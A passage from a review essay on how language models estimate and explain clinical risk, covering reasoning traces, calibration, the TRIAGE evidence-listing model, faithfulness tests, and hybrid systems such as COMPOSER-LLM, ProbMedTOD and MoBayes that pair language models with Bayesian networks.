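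The first cause of polarization is therefore an early verdict in the trace. A language model checked the last sentence of each trace and found an explicit answer in 71.7% of gpt-oss-120b's traces and 44.1% of Qwen3-14B's. These explicit answers cannot fully explain the polarization, because gpt-oss-120b was just as certain after the 28% of traces that didn't end with one. A trace can also settle the answer earlier or imply it without stating it.

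An experiment on non-medical images supports this account. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) blanked out every mention of the final answer in a model's trace and recalculated the answer-token probability. They measured how well the confidence scores ranked right answers above wrong ones, with 0 for random order and 1 for perfect order. The result was 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with a trace, and blanking out the answer raised it back to 0.48. Blanking out the same number of random words raised it only to 0.21. Reasoning often harmed the ranking less when confidence was measured by agreement among ten sampled answers instead of answer-token probability. On mathematical questions about images, reasoning raised the ranking score for agreement from 0.35 to 0.68, but on photographs of cats and dogs it lowered the score.

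The second cause is one-sided evidence. *TRIAGE* shows two traces that gpt-oss-120b wrote about the same patient. One lists prolonged ventilation, low consciousness and falling platelets, and predicts death. The other lists a falling need for oxygen, normal kidney function and a stable circulation, and predicts survival. Both are coherent, but neither gives real weight to the evidence for the other outcome.

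Asking the models to weigh the evidence for both outcomes helped only slightly. The researchers estimated each patient's risk as the share of ten runs that predicted death. With the new instruction, the AUPRC of gpt-oss-120b rose from 28.8% to 30.3% and its ECE fell from 0.236 to 0.205. Qwen3-14B improved less, and its ECE remained above 0.57. Averaging over several runs produces a graded score, but that score can still be badly calibrated.

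### Training a model to list evidence for both outcomes

*TRIAGE* addresses this problem with a model of the same name, which writes in a fixed format that leaves no room for a summary or verdict before the answer. The model lists the evidence for survival in one section and the evidence for death in another. It then writes a heading for the final decision, followed immediately by a single token, 0 for survival or 1 for death. The predicted risk of death comes from the logits of those two tokens.

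To create training examples, the researchers gave a stronger language model the records of past patients. They told it to assume that a patient had died and list only the measurements that supported this, and separately to do the same assuming the patient had survived. It could not mention the other outcome or invent data, and it had to leave a list blank if it found no evidence. The researchers joined the two lists, added the true outcome, and trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the result. They included examples with the lists in each order so that Qwen3-4B would not associate an outcome with a position.

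This differs from a common way of training models to reason, in which a teacher model sees the true outcome and writes reasons for it. In those examples, an argument for death always precedes the answer "death", so the student model can learn to treat its own argument as proof. When every patient has two lists, an argument for death appears whether or not the patient died, so its presence does not reveal the outcome.

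Shin and Kim's results fit this explanation. They trained a model on reasons from a teacher that knew the outcomes. Of the trained model's answer probabilities, 99.8% fell below 0.02 or above 0.98, but its mean AUROC was only 0.66.

The second stage of *TRIAGE* uses reinforcement learning. The model writes eight responses for each patient in a batch, and the reward for each response depends on how its risk compares with those of other patients. Let σ be the log-odds of death from one response about a patient who died, and let σ̄ₛ be the average log-odds for a survivor s. The response receives this penalty, averaged over all survivors in the batch:

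penalty = [max(0, 1 − (σ − σ̄ₛ))]²

The penalty is zero when the predicted odds of death for the patient who died are at least 2.7 times those for the survivor, which is a difference of 1 in log-odds. Suppose the response gives the patient who died a risk of 30%, and a survivor's average risk is 20%. The log-odds are −0.85 and −1.39, a difference of 0.54. This is 0.46 short of 1, and squaring the shortfall gives a penalty of about 0.21. A survivor with an average risk of 10% adds no penalty. The same rule applies in reverse to responses about survivors.

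Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write evidence lists that lead to well-separated risks, while a conventional penalty trains the answer token directly on the true outcome. To score a new patient, the researchers run the model once with each order of the lists and average the two risks.

### How well the trained model predicts

The researchers compared the model with neural networks designed for measurements taken at irregular times. Among these networks, GRU-D had the highest mean AUPRC. The table gives the AUPRC in percent on five public data sets.

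| Data set | Outcome | GRU-D | Best specialized network | TRIAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P12 | Death in hospital | 56.3 | 58.3 | 59.0 |
| P19 | Sepsis within 6 hours | 56.6 | 56.6 | 53.8 |
| MIMIC-III | Death in hospital | 49.0 | 50.5 | 54.1 |
| MIMIC-IV | Death in hospital | 59.2 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| eICU | Death in hospital | 56.4 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
| Mean | | 55.5 | 57.0 | 57.4 |

The language model's mean of 57.4 is about two points above GRU-D's 55.5, but GRU-D is not the best network on every data set. Compared with the best network on each, the language model is clearly ahead only on MIMIC-III. It leads by less than a point on P12, MIMIC-IV and eICU, which is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and it trails on P19. A small language model that writes out evidence can therefore predict about as well as a specialized network, a large improvement on the untrained models. It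 takes about 170 milliseconds per patient and the specialized networks average less than 4, but both are fast enough for an intensive-care unit.

Calibration improved, with the mean ECE falling from 0.180 after supervised training to 0.038 after reinforcement learning. Some of this improvement probably has little to do with the reasoning. Only 4% to 18% of the patients had the outcome, but the supervised stage used equal numbers of patients with and without it, which teaches a model to overestimate risk. The reinforcement stage restored the true proportions. The comparison between patients also contributed little to calibration. In a separate experiment on P12, a simpler reward that treated each patient alone reduced the ECE from 0.246 to 0.087, compared with 0.079 for the comparative reward.

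The calibration results omit GRU-D, the other specialized networks, and Platt scaling, which was enough to correct most of MedJev's overestimation of deaths. The finished model's low ECE is a strength, but a hospital might have achieved a similar ECE with a simple correction after the supervised stage.

In Shin and Kim's study, reinforcement learning improved discrimination as well as calibration. It reduced the share of extreme probabilities from 99.8% to 31% and raised the mean AUROC from 0.66 to 0.87. Platt scaling could not have produced the increase in AUROC.

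### Does the trace itself help?

To test whether writing a trace helps, researchers have to train the same language model with and without one, rather than compare a trained model with a specialized network. *TRIAGE* includes such a comparison on P12, using supervised training only. A version that gave only the answer had an AUPRC of 53.4%, and the version with evidence for both outcomes had 56.4%. Their standard deviations across five splits of the data were 2.2 and 1.9 points. Because these ranges overlap, the three-point gain may not be real and is weak evidence that two-sided reasoning improves prediction. A version trained on reasons for the true outcome alone reached only 43.1%, even after the researchers averaged ten runs per patient, which is good evidence that one-sided reasoning harms prediction.

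Shin and Kim's model performed slightly worse when it listed evidence first than when it answered directly, with a mean AUROC of 0.866 compared with 0.873 and an AUPRC of 48% compared with 52%. Together, the two studies suggest that a well-trained model can give written reasons with little or no loss of accuracy. That would still be useful to a clinician who wants reasons, provided the reasons are informative.

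Reasoning text may also help more during training than during prediction. In *EHR-R1* (2025), adding such text to the training data raised a small model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.51 to 0.53 even when the model answered without writing a trace. A version with 72 billion parameters gained about as much. Writing a trace before answering helped only models that had received this training. A hospital could therefore get some of the benefit from a model that never writes a trace.

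Other studies report larger gains. In *ReMedi*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on reasons written with the true outcome as a hint, and improved F1 by up to 19.9% over earlier methods. But F1 depends only on the final yes-or-no classifications, so a model could score well while giving every patient a risk near zero or one. *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (2026) found that a thinking mode helped a model list more of a patient's later diagnoses as candidates. A trace could plausibly help in this way, since considering several conditions in turn can bring up ones that a direct answer would miss, but this result does not show that the probabilities improved.

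The comparison with traditional models that most favours language-model reasoning comes from a setting with little data. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents Cedar, a system that reasons over a child's record and cites the values it relies on. In a cohort of 2,489 young people with type 2 diabetes, Cedar predicted seven outcomes with a mean AUROC of 0.82 without training on the task, compared with 0.70 for conventional machine learning. Its advantage was largest for outcomes such as abnormal blood fats, which doctors test for only occasionally, so the trained models had few examples.

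The reasoning procedure does not seem to explain this advantage, because a single query to the same language model did about as well as the full system. The model's existing medical knowledge is a more likely reason. Cedar also did worse than trained models at predicting death in hospital on MIMIC-IV, where examples are plentiful. *TRIAGE* reports a similar pattern. With only 1% of the P12 training data, or roughly 100 patients, its model reached an AUPRC of 40.0%, compared with 35.3% for GRU-D, though both results varied widely between runs. With 5% of the data, the difference shrank to one point.

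### Does the risk depend on the cited evidence?

In *TRIAGE*, two clinicians rated explanations for 30 patients on a scale from 1 to 5. The two-sided explanations averaged 4.55 for helpfulness and the one-sided ones 3.93, with almost no difference in medical correctness. GPT-5.1's explanations scored higher still, at 4.73, although its predictions on P12 were much worse, with an AUPRC of 49.3% compared with 59.0%. How highly clinicians rate an explanation is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the prediction.

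To test faithfulness, the researchers erased measurements from the records of 1,000 patients in P12 and had the model predict again. For each patient, they picked some of the sentences in the section supporting the predicted outcome. GPT-5.1 identified the measurements behind those sentences, and a script erased them. As a control, the researchers erased the same number of measurements at random.

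Erasing measurements at random hardly changed the predictions, but erasing the cited measurements changed them more as the share of selected sentences grew. When the researchers erased the evidence for every sentence, agreement with the original predictions fell below chance, so patients originally predicted to survive now tended to get higher predicted risks than those originally predicted to die.

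The written explanations also changed after the researchers erased the evidence for half the sentences. GPT-5.1 compared the old and new explanations without knowing which sentences had been targeted. On a scale from 1 (fully retained) to 5 (absent), the targeted sentences averaged 4.63 and the others 1.86. In a separate check, only 1.3% of the explanations cited a feature or value that was not in the record.

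These results show that the model mostly cites real measurements and that its predicted risk depends on them. But the comparison with random erasure probably exaggerates the effect. When a sentence described the general course of a patient's blood pressure, the script erased the whole series, whereas random erasure removed scattered values and left most series largely readable. A fairer control would erase whole series that the explanation did not cite.

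The test also cannot show that the written text influenced the predicted risk. Suppose a model calculated the risk directly from the record, without using its explanation. If low blood pressure and high potassium raised the predicted risk, erasing them would lower it whether or not the explanation mentioned them. To find out whether the text had an effect, researchers would have to change it and keep the record the same. Erasing cited data also does not reveal an influence that the explanation leaves out, such as the referring doctor's "?PE" in the invented case of the woman with a lung clot.

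Even if the lists are faithful, they leave out how the model weighed them. *TRIAGE* claims that its format shows why the opposing findings counted for less, but in its training examples neither section may mention the other outcome, and the answer comes directly after the second section. A clinician may read that a patient is fully conscious but has acidic blood and failing kidneys, and then see a risk of 35%. The same two lists could precede a risk of 60%, with nothing in the text to explain the difference. Adding an explanation is difficult, because a sentence on why one side outweighs the other would also give away the answer and could push the risk back towards zero or one.

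## What does a language model add when another model computes the probability?

In *TRIAGE*, one language model lists the evidence and produces the probability, but its text doesn't show how the evidence led to the number. Other systems compute the probability with a separate probabilistic model, such as a neural network or a Bayesian network, and use the language model to explain the result, find evidence in clinical notes, draft the network or talk to the patient. If the probabilistic model is a Bayesian network, anyone can check the calculation. The language model can still introduce errors when it converts text into data or describes data in text.

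### Explaining a number that another model produced

*DiagnoLLM* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that detects Alzheimer's disease from gene activity. A tissue sample contains many types of cell, so a statistical model first estimates how active each gene is in each type. A small neural network combines these estimates with genetic data, age and sex, and classifies the patient with 88% accuracy. A method called Integrated Gradients then divides the credit for the result among the inputs, much as SHAP does. A language model receives the network's probability and the five inputs with the most credit, and writes one report for the doctor and another for the patient.

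Xu and colleagues report that evaluators found these texts accurate, useful and suited to their readers. These ratings measure plausibility, but a report is faithful only if the feature attribution matches how the network reached its result and the text matches the attribution.

It is doubtful that the attributions reflect how the network reached its result, because the impossibility proof by Bilodeau and colleagues covers Integrated Gradients as well as SHAP. The text can also fail to reflect the attributions. The language model draws on general medical knowledge as well as the five inputs, so it may mention brain inflammation, which occurs in Alzheimer's disease but played no part in this patient's result. A doctor reading the report could not tell which sentences came from the patient's inputs and which from general knowledge.

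With a Bayesian network, there is no doubt about attribution, because the probabilities that explain its result are the ones used to compute it. *An exploratory study of hybrid explanation of Bayesian network derived likelihood ratios* (Keppens, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could explain the output of four such networks. The networks came from law and forensics, but their output was a likelihood ratio, which works the same way in medicine. At first, GPT-5.4 received only the network and had to calculate the ratio itself, 100 times for each network.

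Most answers were right apart from rounding, but GPT-5.4 made a serious error on one network, which describes traces that pass between a suspect and a victim. The correct ratio was 18.07. In nearly half the runs GPT-5.4 gave about 390, which results from ignoring a piece of evidence already known. A typical explanation in those runs included a false statistical argument that this evidence made no difference, and nothing in it would have warned a reader who did not know the right answer.

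Keppens then gave GPT-5.4 the exact probabilities and the ratio, and told it not to recalculate them. The model now reported the ratio correctly in every run. It also avoided a common mistake, which doctors can also make with test results. When Keppens suggested that the evidence made the suspect 18 times more likely to be guilty, GPT-5.4 replied that the evidence was 18 times more likely if the suspect was guilty.

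A summary can give the correct number but an uninformative reason for it. In another of the networks, a juror learns after an acquittal that the defendant had committed earlier offences. The likelihood ratio is 0.66, which slightly favours innocence, because the police more readily charge an innocent person who has a record. The record therefore helps explain a charge that the evidence did not support. When Keppens gave GPT-5.4 only the exact probabilities, its summary merely restated that a record was less probable if the defendant was guilty. When Keppens also supplied intermediate results, which show how each part of the network affects its neighbours, the summary often gave the real reason.

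A language model therefore explains a calculation better when it receives more of that calculation. Keppens checked the numbers over 100 runs but judged the reasons from selected examples, so how often the explanations are wrong is still unknown.

Software can also write explanations without a language model. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that traces the routes by which evidence affects the probability of a disease, orders them by strength and describes them in sentences. In a medical evaluation, users found these explanations significantly more useful than those from an existing method. Text produced by fixed rules is less likely to add outside material, but Keppens notes that templates often produce repetitive descriptions, and a doctor cannot ask them a follow-up question.

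### Reading the notes when a risk score is unsure

A language model can explain a prediction without changing it. It can also improve the prediction by extracting facts from free text for the probabilistic model to use.

Two emergency departments in San Diego use COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Every hour, it uses vital signs, laboratory results and other structured data, but not clinical notes, to estimate whether a patient will develop sepsis in the next four hours. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes COMPOSER-LLM, which adds a language model for uncertain cases only. A COMPOSER score above 0.75 triggers an alert immediately, and a score below 0.5 never does. For scores in between, COMPOSER-LLM uses the clinical notes.

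Mixtral 8x7B, an open model running inside the hospital's own cloud, looks for about 50 signs, such as fever, raised lactate or a positive blood culture. For each sign, a search retrieves the five most relevant passages, and the model answers yes or no with a short justification. It does this three times and the majority answer counts. A Bayesian calculator then takes the signs that are present and ranks severe sepsis against 18 other conditions, many of which resemble it, including heart failure and pulmonary embolism:

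P(disease | signs) ∝ P(disease) × P(sign 1 | disease) × P(sign 2 | disease) × …

The system sends an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five conditions and the language model has found a suspicion of bacterial infection in the notes.

Shashikumar and colleagues compared this design with simpler ones on past patients whose COMPOSER score had exceeded 0.5 at least once:

| System | Patients with sepsis caught | Alerts that were correct |
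|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone | 72.9% | 22.6% |
| Language model asked directly whether the patient has sepsis | 34.4% | 35.1% |
| Language model extracts signs, calculator scores sepsis only | 72.1% | 31.9% |
| Language model extracts signs, calculator ranks 19 conditions | 72.1% | 52.9% |

The full system did about as well when it ran on live data from 754 emergency visits without showing its alerts to staff. It caught 70.8% of the patients with sepsis, and 58.2% of its alerts were correct, compared with 25.1% of alerts from COMPOSER alone. The same language model, reading the same notes, was much more useful for finding signs of sepsis than for judging whether a patient had it. Mixtral is now an old model, though, and a current one might do better when asked for that judgment directly.

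The researchers also undercounted the full system's false alarms. An alert requires severe sepsis to be among the top five conditions. They counted such an alert as correct if the patient had sepsis, but if the patient did not, they counted it as false only when severe sepsis ranked first. If the system ranked severe sepsis third for a patient who had heart failure and not sepsis, it could issue a false alert that the figures leave out, so staff would see more false alarms than the table shows.

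The calculator's posteriors should also be treated with caution. Shashikumar and colleagues adjusted the probability of each sign in each disease until the system performed well on a month of earlier patients, rather than taking these values from patient records. Values chosen this way may rank the conditions well without giving accurate probabilities for them.

The hospitals later began showing the alerts to staff. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) compares 2,539 alerts before the change with 1,978 after it. The share that clinicians dismissed with "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%, and the time to antibiotics did not change significantly. The study had no comparison hospital. The system's design may also explain some of the drop in dismissals, because in uncertain cases it sends an alert only if the notes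 already suggest a bacterial infection, and clinicians are likely to agree with an alert that matches their own suspicion.

### Drafting the network

A Bayesian calculation needs a list of diseases and findings, the links between them and a probability for each link. Experts have traditionally supplied these, which takes a lot of time. *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (2025) uses language models in place of the experts, and demonstrates a network that can estimate a person's stress level using sleep and lifestyle data.

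In *ProbMedTOD*, Saley, Gurnani and colleagues (2026) automate the whole process of building a network for diagnosis. A language model first collects symptoms and risk factors from about a hundred patient notes and merges synonyms such as "wheeze" and "wheezing". It then finds a reference page on each disease, from sources such as the British National Health Service, and links the disease only to the symptoms and risk factors that the page supports. Finally, it estimates the strength of each link from what it learned in training. The largest network, with 49 diseases, 104 symptoms and 70 risk factors, cost $16 to build.

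Under a rule called noisy-OR, each risk factor has its own independent chance of causing the disease, so nobody has to estimate a probability for every combination of factors. If a disease has a baseline probability of 1%, and two risk factors have a 10% and a 20% chance of causing it, the probability for a patient with both is 1 − (0.99 × 0.90 × 0.80), or about 29%.

Given a patient's findings, the network alone ranked the correct disease first for 38% of synthetic patients, who had 49 possible diagnoses, and for 27% of real lung patients, who had 17. Random ranking would be right for 2% and 6%. The network's posteriors were badly overconfident. Saley and colleagues reduced this with temperatures of about 5 and 7, which lowered the Brier score for the leading diagnosis from 0.39 to 0.22 on the synthetic patients and from 0.44 to 0.18 on the lung patients.

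The language model's estimates of how often each disease causes each symptom were also weak. Saley and colleagues compared them with a network built from a million synthetic patient records, using a discrepancy score where zero means perfect agreement. The estimates scored 0.38, and random numbers drawn from a bell curve scored 0.41. The margin is small, though the researchers take it as support for the estimates.

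The links between diseases and findings seem to matter more than their exact strengths. When a small language model, Qwen3-4B, conducted the interviews, the system ranked the right disease first for 47% of patients using the record-based list of findings and automatically drafted links. Replacing those links with ones from the records raised this to 59%, and replacing the strengths as well raised it only to 62%. A hospital with limited expert time would therefore do better to have doctors check which diseases cause which findings than refine the percentages.

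### Talking to the patient while a separate program calculates

The systems described so far start from existing notes or findings. In *MOBAYES*, Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026) describe MoBayes, a system that interviews the patient. It uses the language model only to turn the patient's words into data and to put the next question into ordinary speech. A separate Bayesian module does everything else, including the diagnosis, and the language model never receives its probabilities.

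The Bayesian module uses a table of each disease's prior probability and how often each finding occurs in patients with that disease. For the main tests, Kesmen and colleagues calculated the table from about a million records in DDXPlus, the same collection of synthetic patients that Saley and colleagues used.

Each answer from the patient becomes an evidence triple of a finding, its value and a confidence weight. Fixed rules handle plain answers such as "yes". For unclear answers, the language model picks one of five labels, from "very likely" to "very unlikely", each with a fixed weight c (1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.05). For example, "I think I had a fever" becomes (fever, yes, 0.5). Kesmen and colleagues use labels because language models are better at ranking than at stating calibrated probabilities.

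The module then updates the probability of every disease d:

new P(d) ∝ old P(d) × [c × P(finding | d) + (1 − c)]

With a weight of 1, this is Bayes' theorem. As the weight approaches zero, the expression in brackets approaches 1 for every disease, so the answer has less and less effect on the probabilities.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a breathless patient has one of three diseases. Fever occurs in 80% of patients with pneumonia and in 20% of those with heart failure or a pulmonary embolism. If the patient says "I think so" when asked about fever, the bracket for pneumonia is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5, or 0.9, and the bracket for each of the others is 0.6. Multiplying by the old probabilities gives 0.45, 0.18 and 0.12. Dividing each by their sum, 0.75, gives the new probabilities:

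| Disease | Before the question | After "I think so" (c = 0.5) | After a clear "yes" (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Heart failure | 30% | 24% | 12% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 20% | 16% | 8% |

To choose its next question, the module looks for the finding that should reduce its uncertainty most. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is zero when one disease is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after each possible answer, weighted by how probable the answer is:

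gain = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

Before the fever question, the entropy in the example is 1.49 bits. A clear "yes" would lower it to 0.92, and a clear "no" would leave it almost unchanged at 1.50. Since the patient has a 50% chance of having had a fever, the expected entropy after the answer is 1.21, a gain of 0.28. Suppose that swelling of one leg occurs in half of patients with an embolism and 5% of the others. Asking about it would gain only 0.16, because the answer is usually "no", so the module would ask about fever first. But the rule doesn't account for danger, and a clinician might well ask about the leg first because an embolism can kill quickly.

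The interview lasts at least 12 questions. After that, MoBayes gives a diagnosis as soon as the probability of one disease reaches a chosen threshold, and it abstains if none does before the questions run out. Raising the threshold makes diagnoses fewer but more accurate. With GPT-5.4-nano as the language model, MoBayes was right for 78% of 50 patients when it always had to answer. With a threshold of 95%, it diagnosed 64% of the patients and was right for 88% of those.

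If MoBayes's posteriors were calibrated, it should have been right at least 95% of the time at that threshold. The shortfall comes from only 32 patients and could be chance, but overconfidence is to be expected because MoBayes multiplies the probabilities of related findings, such as fever and chills, as if they were independent. COMPOSER-LLM and ProbMedTOD make the same assumption.

### Does the separation improve the diagnosis?

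On the same 50 patients, GPT-5.4 got 60% right (95% confidence interval 46% to 72%) when it conducted the whole interview alone, at a cost of about 20 cents per patient. MoBayes got 78% right (66% to 90%) with the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano, at about 1.4 cents per patient. The sample is small, and the confidence intervals overlap.

A second comparison on 100 DDXPlus patients used GPT-5.4-nano in nearly every system. MoBayes got 82% right. The best rival got 60%, using a prompt to make the model do the Bayesian reasoning in its own text by stating a posterior for each leading disease and updating it with likelihood ratios. Writing out Bayes' theorem in a reasoning trace therefore worked much less well than calculating it with a program, but MoBayes also had better information. Its table came from a million records of the kind it was tested on, while the prompted model had only its general knowledge.

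Kesmen and colleagues tried to separate the two advantages by having GPT-5.4 write the table for 18 diseases. They also asked it separately for the probabilities they used to generate the test patients. MoBayes with GPT-5.4-nano got 70% right, compared with 52% for GPT-5.4-nano alone and 72% for GPT-5.4 alone. With Google's models, MoBayes got 64%, the small model alone 62% and the large one 70%. MoBayes therefore outperformed the small models but not the large ones, although Kesmen and colleagues conclude that it still outperforms the standalone system.

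The separate calculation gave MoBayes no advantage over a large model with the same knowledge, even though the researchers drew each test patient's findings independently, as the calculation assumes. The calculation did let a small, cheap model come close to the large one, which could matter to a clinic that cannot afford the large model or cannot send patient data to it.

Results on AgentClinic-MedQA, whose cases come from US medical licensing questions, support the same conclusion. No patient records were available, so GPT-5.4-nano wrote most of MoBayes's table. On the first 50 cases, MoBayes got 76% right and the best large model alone got 66%. But over 100 cases MoBayes fell to 70%, while GPT-5.4-nano with an ordinary chain of thought got 71% and a version of MEDDxAgent, in which several copies of a language model share the work, got 80%. MoBayes has clearly beaten every alternative only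 where its table was based on plentiful records.

In all of these tests, a language model played the patient from a written profile. Real people forget, misunderstand and contradict themselves more often. Kesmen and colleagues did include some difficult simulated patients. When the patient was distrustful, the standalone model reached a diagnosis in 36% of cases and MoBayes in 96%. When it reached a diagnosis, MoBayes was right almost as often as the standalone model.

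MoBayes can diagnose only the diseases in its table. After the opening complaint, it also ignores anything the patient says that does not answer the question asked. For example, it would ignore a remark about a brother's torn aorta, as a conventional risk score would. A standalone language model reads the whole conversation and can use such a remark.

### Giving the language model the final say

ProbMedTOD keeps more of that flexibility. A language model extracts the findings and the network computes a posterior for each disease, much as in MoBayes. But a language model then reads those posteriors alongside the conversation, chooses the next question and decides when to stop. At the end, it weighs the posteriors against what the patient said and writes its own ranking of five diagnoses.

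The network helped small language models considerably but barely helped large ones. On its own, Qwen3-8B ranked the correct disease first for 37% of the DDXPlus patients and 38% of the lung patients. With the network, it did so for 48% and 49%. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 70% to 67% on the DDXPlus patients and from 63% to 64% on the lung patients when the network was added. Saley and colleagues suggest that the larger models already do much of this reasoning without the network.

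A wrong network can also worsen a good model's ranking. Saley and colleagues scored each ranking as 1 if the right disease came first, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The network raised Gemini's average score by 0.05 in the 78% of DDXPlus cases where the network's final list included the right disease, and lowered it by 0.23 in the rest. Some of that loss may come from interviews that went badly for other reasons, but the loss suggests that Gemini often followed the network when its own ranking would have been better.

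Letting the language model choose the questions seems to help somewhat. In six of eight comparisons, ProbMedTOD did worse when it instead asked the question with the highest expected information gain. Kesmen and colleagues also improved on that rule, without using the language model. When MoBayes gave extra weight to questions that separate the three leading diseases, its accuracy on the 50 DDXPlus patients rose from 76% to 88%, though the researchers tried several settings on those same patients.

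ProbMedTOD's flexibility means that the network's calculation no longer explains the diagnosis. In one example, the network gives tuberculosis a probability of 89% and bronchitis and pneumonia 5% each. If the language model still ranked pneumonia first, the reason would be in its own processing, and a doctor would have only its reasoning trace to go on. Even when the language model agrees with the network, a doctor can't tell from the trace whether it relied on the 89% or reached the same answer independently.

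### What the record of a calculation can explain

MoBayes avoids this problem because its diagnosis is the direct result of the calculation. Its record lists every finding, the weight it received, and the probabilities before and after. This explanation is faithful by construction because it contains the steps that produced the answer. The record and the table together are the whole computation, so Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that any explanation shorter than the computation loses something does not apply.

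A doctor can use the record to see exactly what a finding contributed. In the invented case of the breathless patient, removing the uncertain report of fever and recalculating lowers the probability of pneumonia from 60% back to 50%. *TRIAGE* needed an experiment on 1,000 patients to get even indirect evidence of this kind about its model.

The record faithfully shows only what the Bayesian module did with the data it received, and those data are often wrong. Kesmen and colleagues examined 83 wrong diagnoses across six versions of MoBayes with different language models. In 41 of them, the module had received more than two findings that the patient did not have. These false findings may have come from the language model that phrased the question, the one that played the patient or the one that interpreted the reply. Sixteen of the wrong diagnoses involved diseases that the table could not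 reliably distinguish even with perfect information.

The wording of a question can change what an answer means. In a sample interview about a collapsed lung, one of the findings was "heartbreaking" pain. The patient had already used that word to describe a pain like a knife-stroke, but the language model asked whether the pain was "emotionally overwhelming", and the patient said yes. A record that lists only the finding and its value would not show that the meaning had changed.

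A separate calculation also changes the problem of hidden influences, such as the referring doctor's "?PE" in the case of the woman with a lung clot. In a system like MoBayes, "?PE" could affect the calculation directly only if the developers had included the doctor's suspicion as a finding, as COMPOSER-LLM does with suspected infection. It would then appear in the record. But "?PE" could still influence the language model that reads the letter, for example by making it more likely to classify a vague remark about a sore leg as one-sided swelling. The record would show the swelling but not why the model made the mistake. A clinician could still check that entry against the letter or the patient's leg, which is much easier than checking an unexplained probability of 70%.

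A reader would also have to turn the list of findings and probabilities into an argument. In MoBayes's interview about the collapsed lung, the question of whether the patient had ever had one came fourteenth, after questions about the colour of a rash, recent surgery and alcohol. Doctors can inspect every step, but few would want to read them all. A short prose explanation would have to be written from the record by software, and if a language model wrote it, the text could again differ from the calculation. Keppens's results suggest that the model would copy the numbers correctly, but not that it would always pick out the findings that mattered.

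## Can a language model explain why a diagnosis is uncertain?

A doctor can see from a posterior probability of 60% that a diagnosis is uncertain, but not why it is uncertain or what would settle it. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an intensive-care patient with chest pain, shortness of breath and fatigue. These symptoms fit a heart attack, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the heart muscle. They also fit Takotsubo cardiomyopathy, a sudden weakening of the heart that often follows severe stress. The two conditions look alike at first but differ in treatment and outlook.

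Suppose a model gives a 60% probability of a heart attack. Coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, usually shows a blockage after a heart attack and none in Takotsubo. If the patient has not had an angiogram, the doctor should order one. If the patient has had one and it conflicts with the other findings, repeating it would add little, and an ultrasound scan of the heart's movement might help more. The probability is 60% in both cases, but an uncertainty-aware explanation also covers whether the evidence is enough for a diagnosis, which criterion is unmet or which findings conflict, and therefore which test to do next.

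### Training a model on diagnostic criteria

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four open language models, each with 70 billion parameters, to explain why a diagnosis is uncertain, and called the results ConfiDx. The models had four subtasks: name the disease, list the findings that support it, decide whether the note contains enough evidence, and explain what is missing if it does not.

The researchers used published diagnostic criteria, such as those of the American Diabetes Association, to define what counts as enough evidence for a diagnosis. They chose 18 diseases of the heart, liver and hormonal system with clear criteria. They took 24,367 hospital notes on 12 of these diseases from MIMIC-IV and set aside 409 notes on the other six to test the models on unfamiliar diseases. They removed the diagnosis from each note, along with medication and discharge details that might reveal it.

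A group of language-model agents then marked the passages that met each criterion, and medical experts checked the work. The researchers kept all the evidence in half of the notes and labelled them "complete". They masked some of the evidence in the other half and labelled those notes "uncertain", so the reason for the uncertainty in each note was known. The experts confirmed that the masking had not changed the diagnosis.

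In one example, the note pointed to acute liver failure but did not meet the criterion that the patient has no history of cirrhosis. ConfiDx diagnosed acute liver failure and explained that the patient might instead have a sudden worsening of existing cirrhosis, though this was less likely. The untuned version of the same model got the diagnosis wrong.

Masking made it possible to label thousands of notes, but it creates uncertainty only by removing evidence, never by adding conflicting evidence. The patients also had the findings that were masked, whereas in practice a patient who doesn't meet a criterion may not have the disease.

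### How well ConfiDx recognizes and explains uncertainty

The best untuned model recognized only 5.7% of the uncertain notes. After fine-tuning, the four models recognized 59% to 66%. Zhou and colleagues also report F1 scores, which take false alarms into account. Because half of the test notes were complete, the two figures together imply roughly how many complete notes each model wrongly flagged as uncertain:

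| Test notes | Uncertain notes flagged | Complete notes flagged (implied) | Explanations of uncertainty that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same diseases, same hospital | 59–66% | 20–25% | 21–25% |
| Same diseases, Minnesota hospital | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| Six unseen diseases | 47% | 42% | 14–19% |

On diseases from their training, the fine-tuned models clearly distinguished uncertain notes from complete ones, even at another hospital. On unseen diseases, they flagged complete notes almost as often as uncertain ones. Zhou and colleagues call this fair robustness because the untuned models recognized under 5% of the uncertain notes, but most of the improvement seems to come from flagging more notes of both kinds. ConfiDx appears to have learned the criteria for its training diseases rather than a general ability to check a patient against criteria.

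Explaining the uncertainty was harder than recognizing it. The untuned models almost never explained it correctly, averaging 0.017, and the fine-tuned models scored between 0.214 and 0.245. Some of the failures probably involve notes that a model never recognized as uncertain, but even if all the unrecognized notes counted as failures, the best model would have correctly explained only about 37% of the cases it recognized. The models were much better at listing the findings that supported a diagnosis, where fine-tuning raised scores from 0.45–0.56 to roughly 0.64–0.71. Supporting findings are in the note, but naming a missing finding requires knowledge of the criteria for the right disease.

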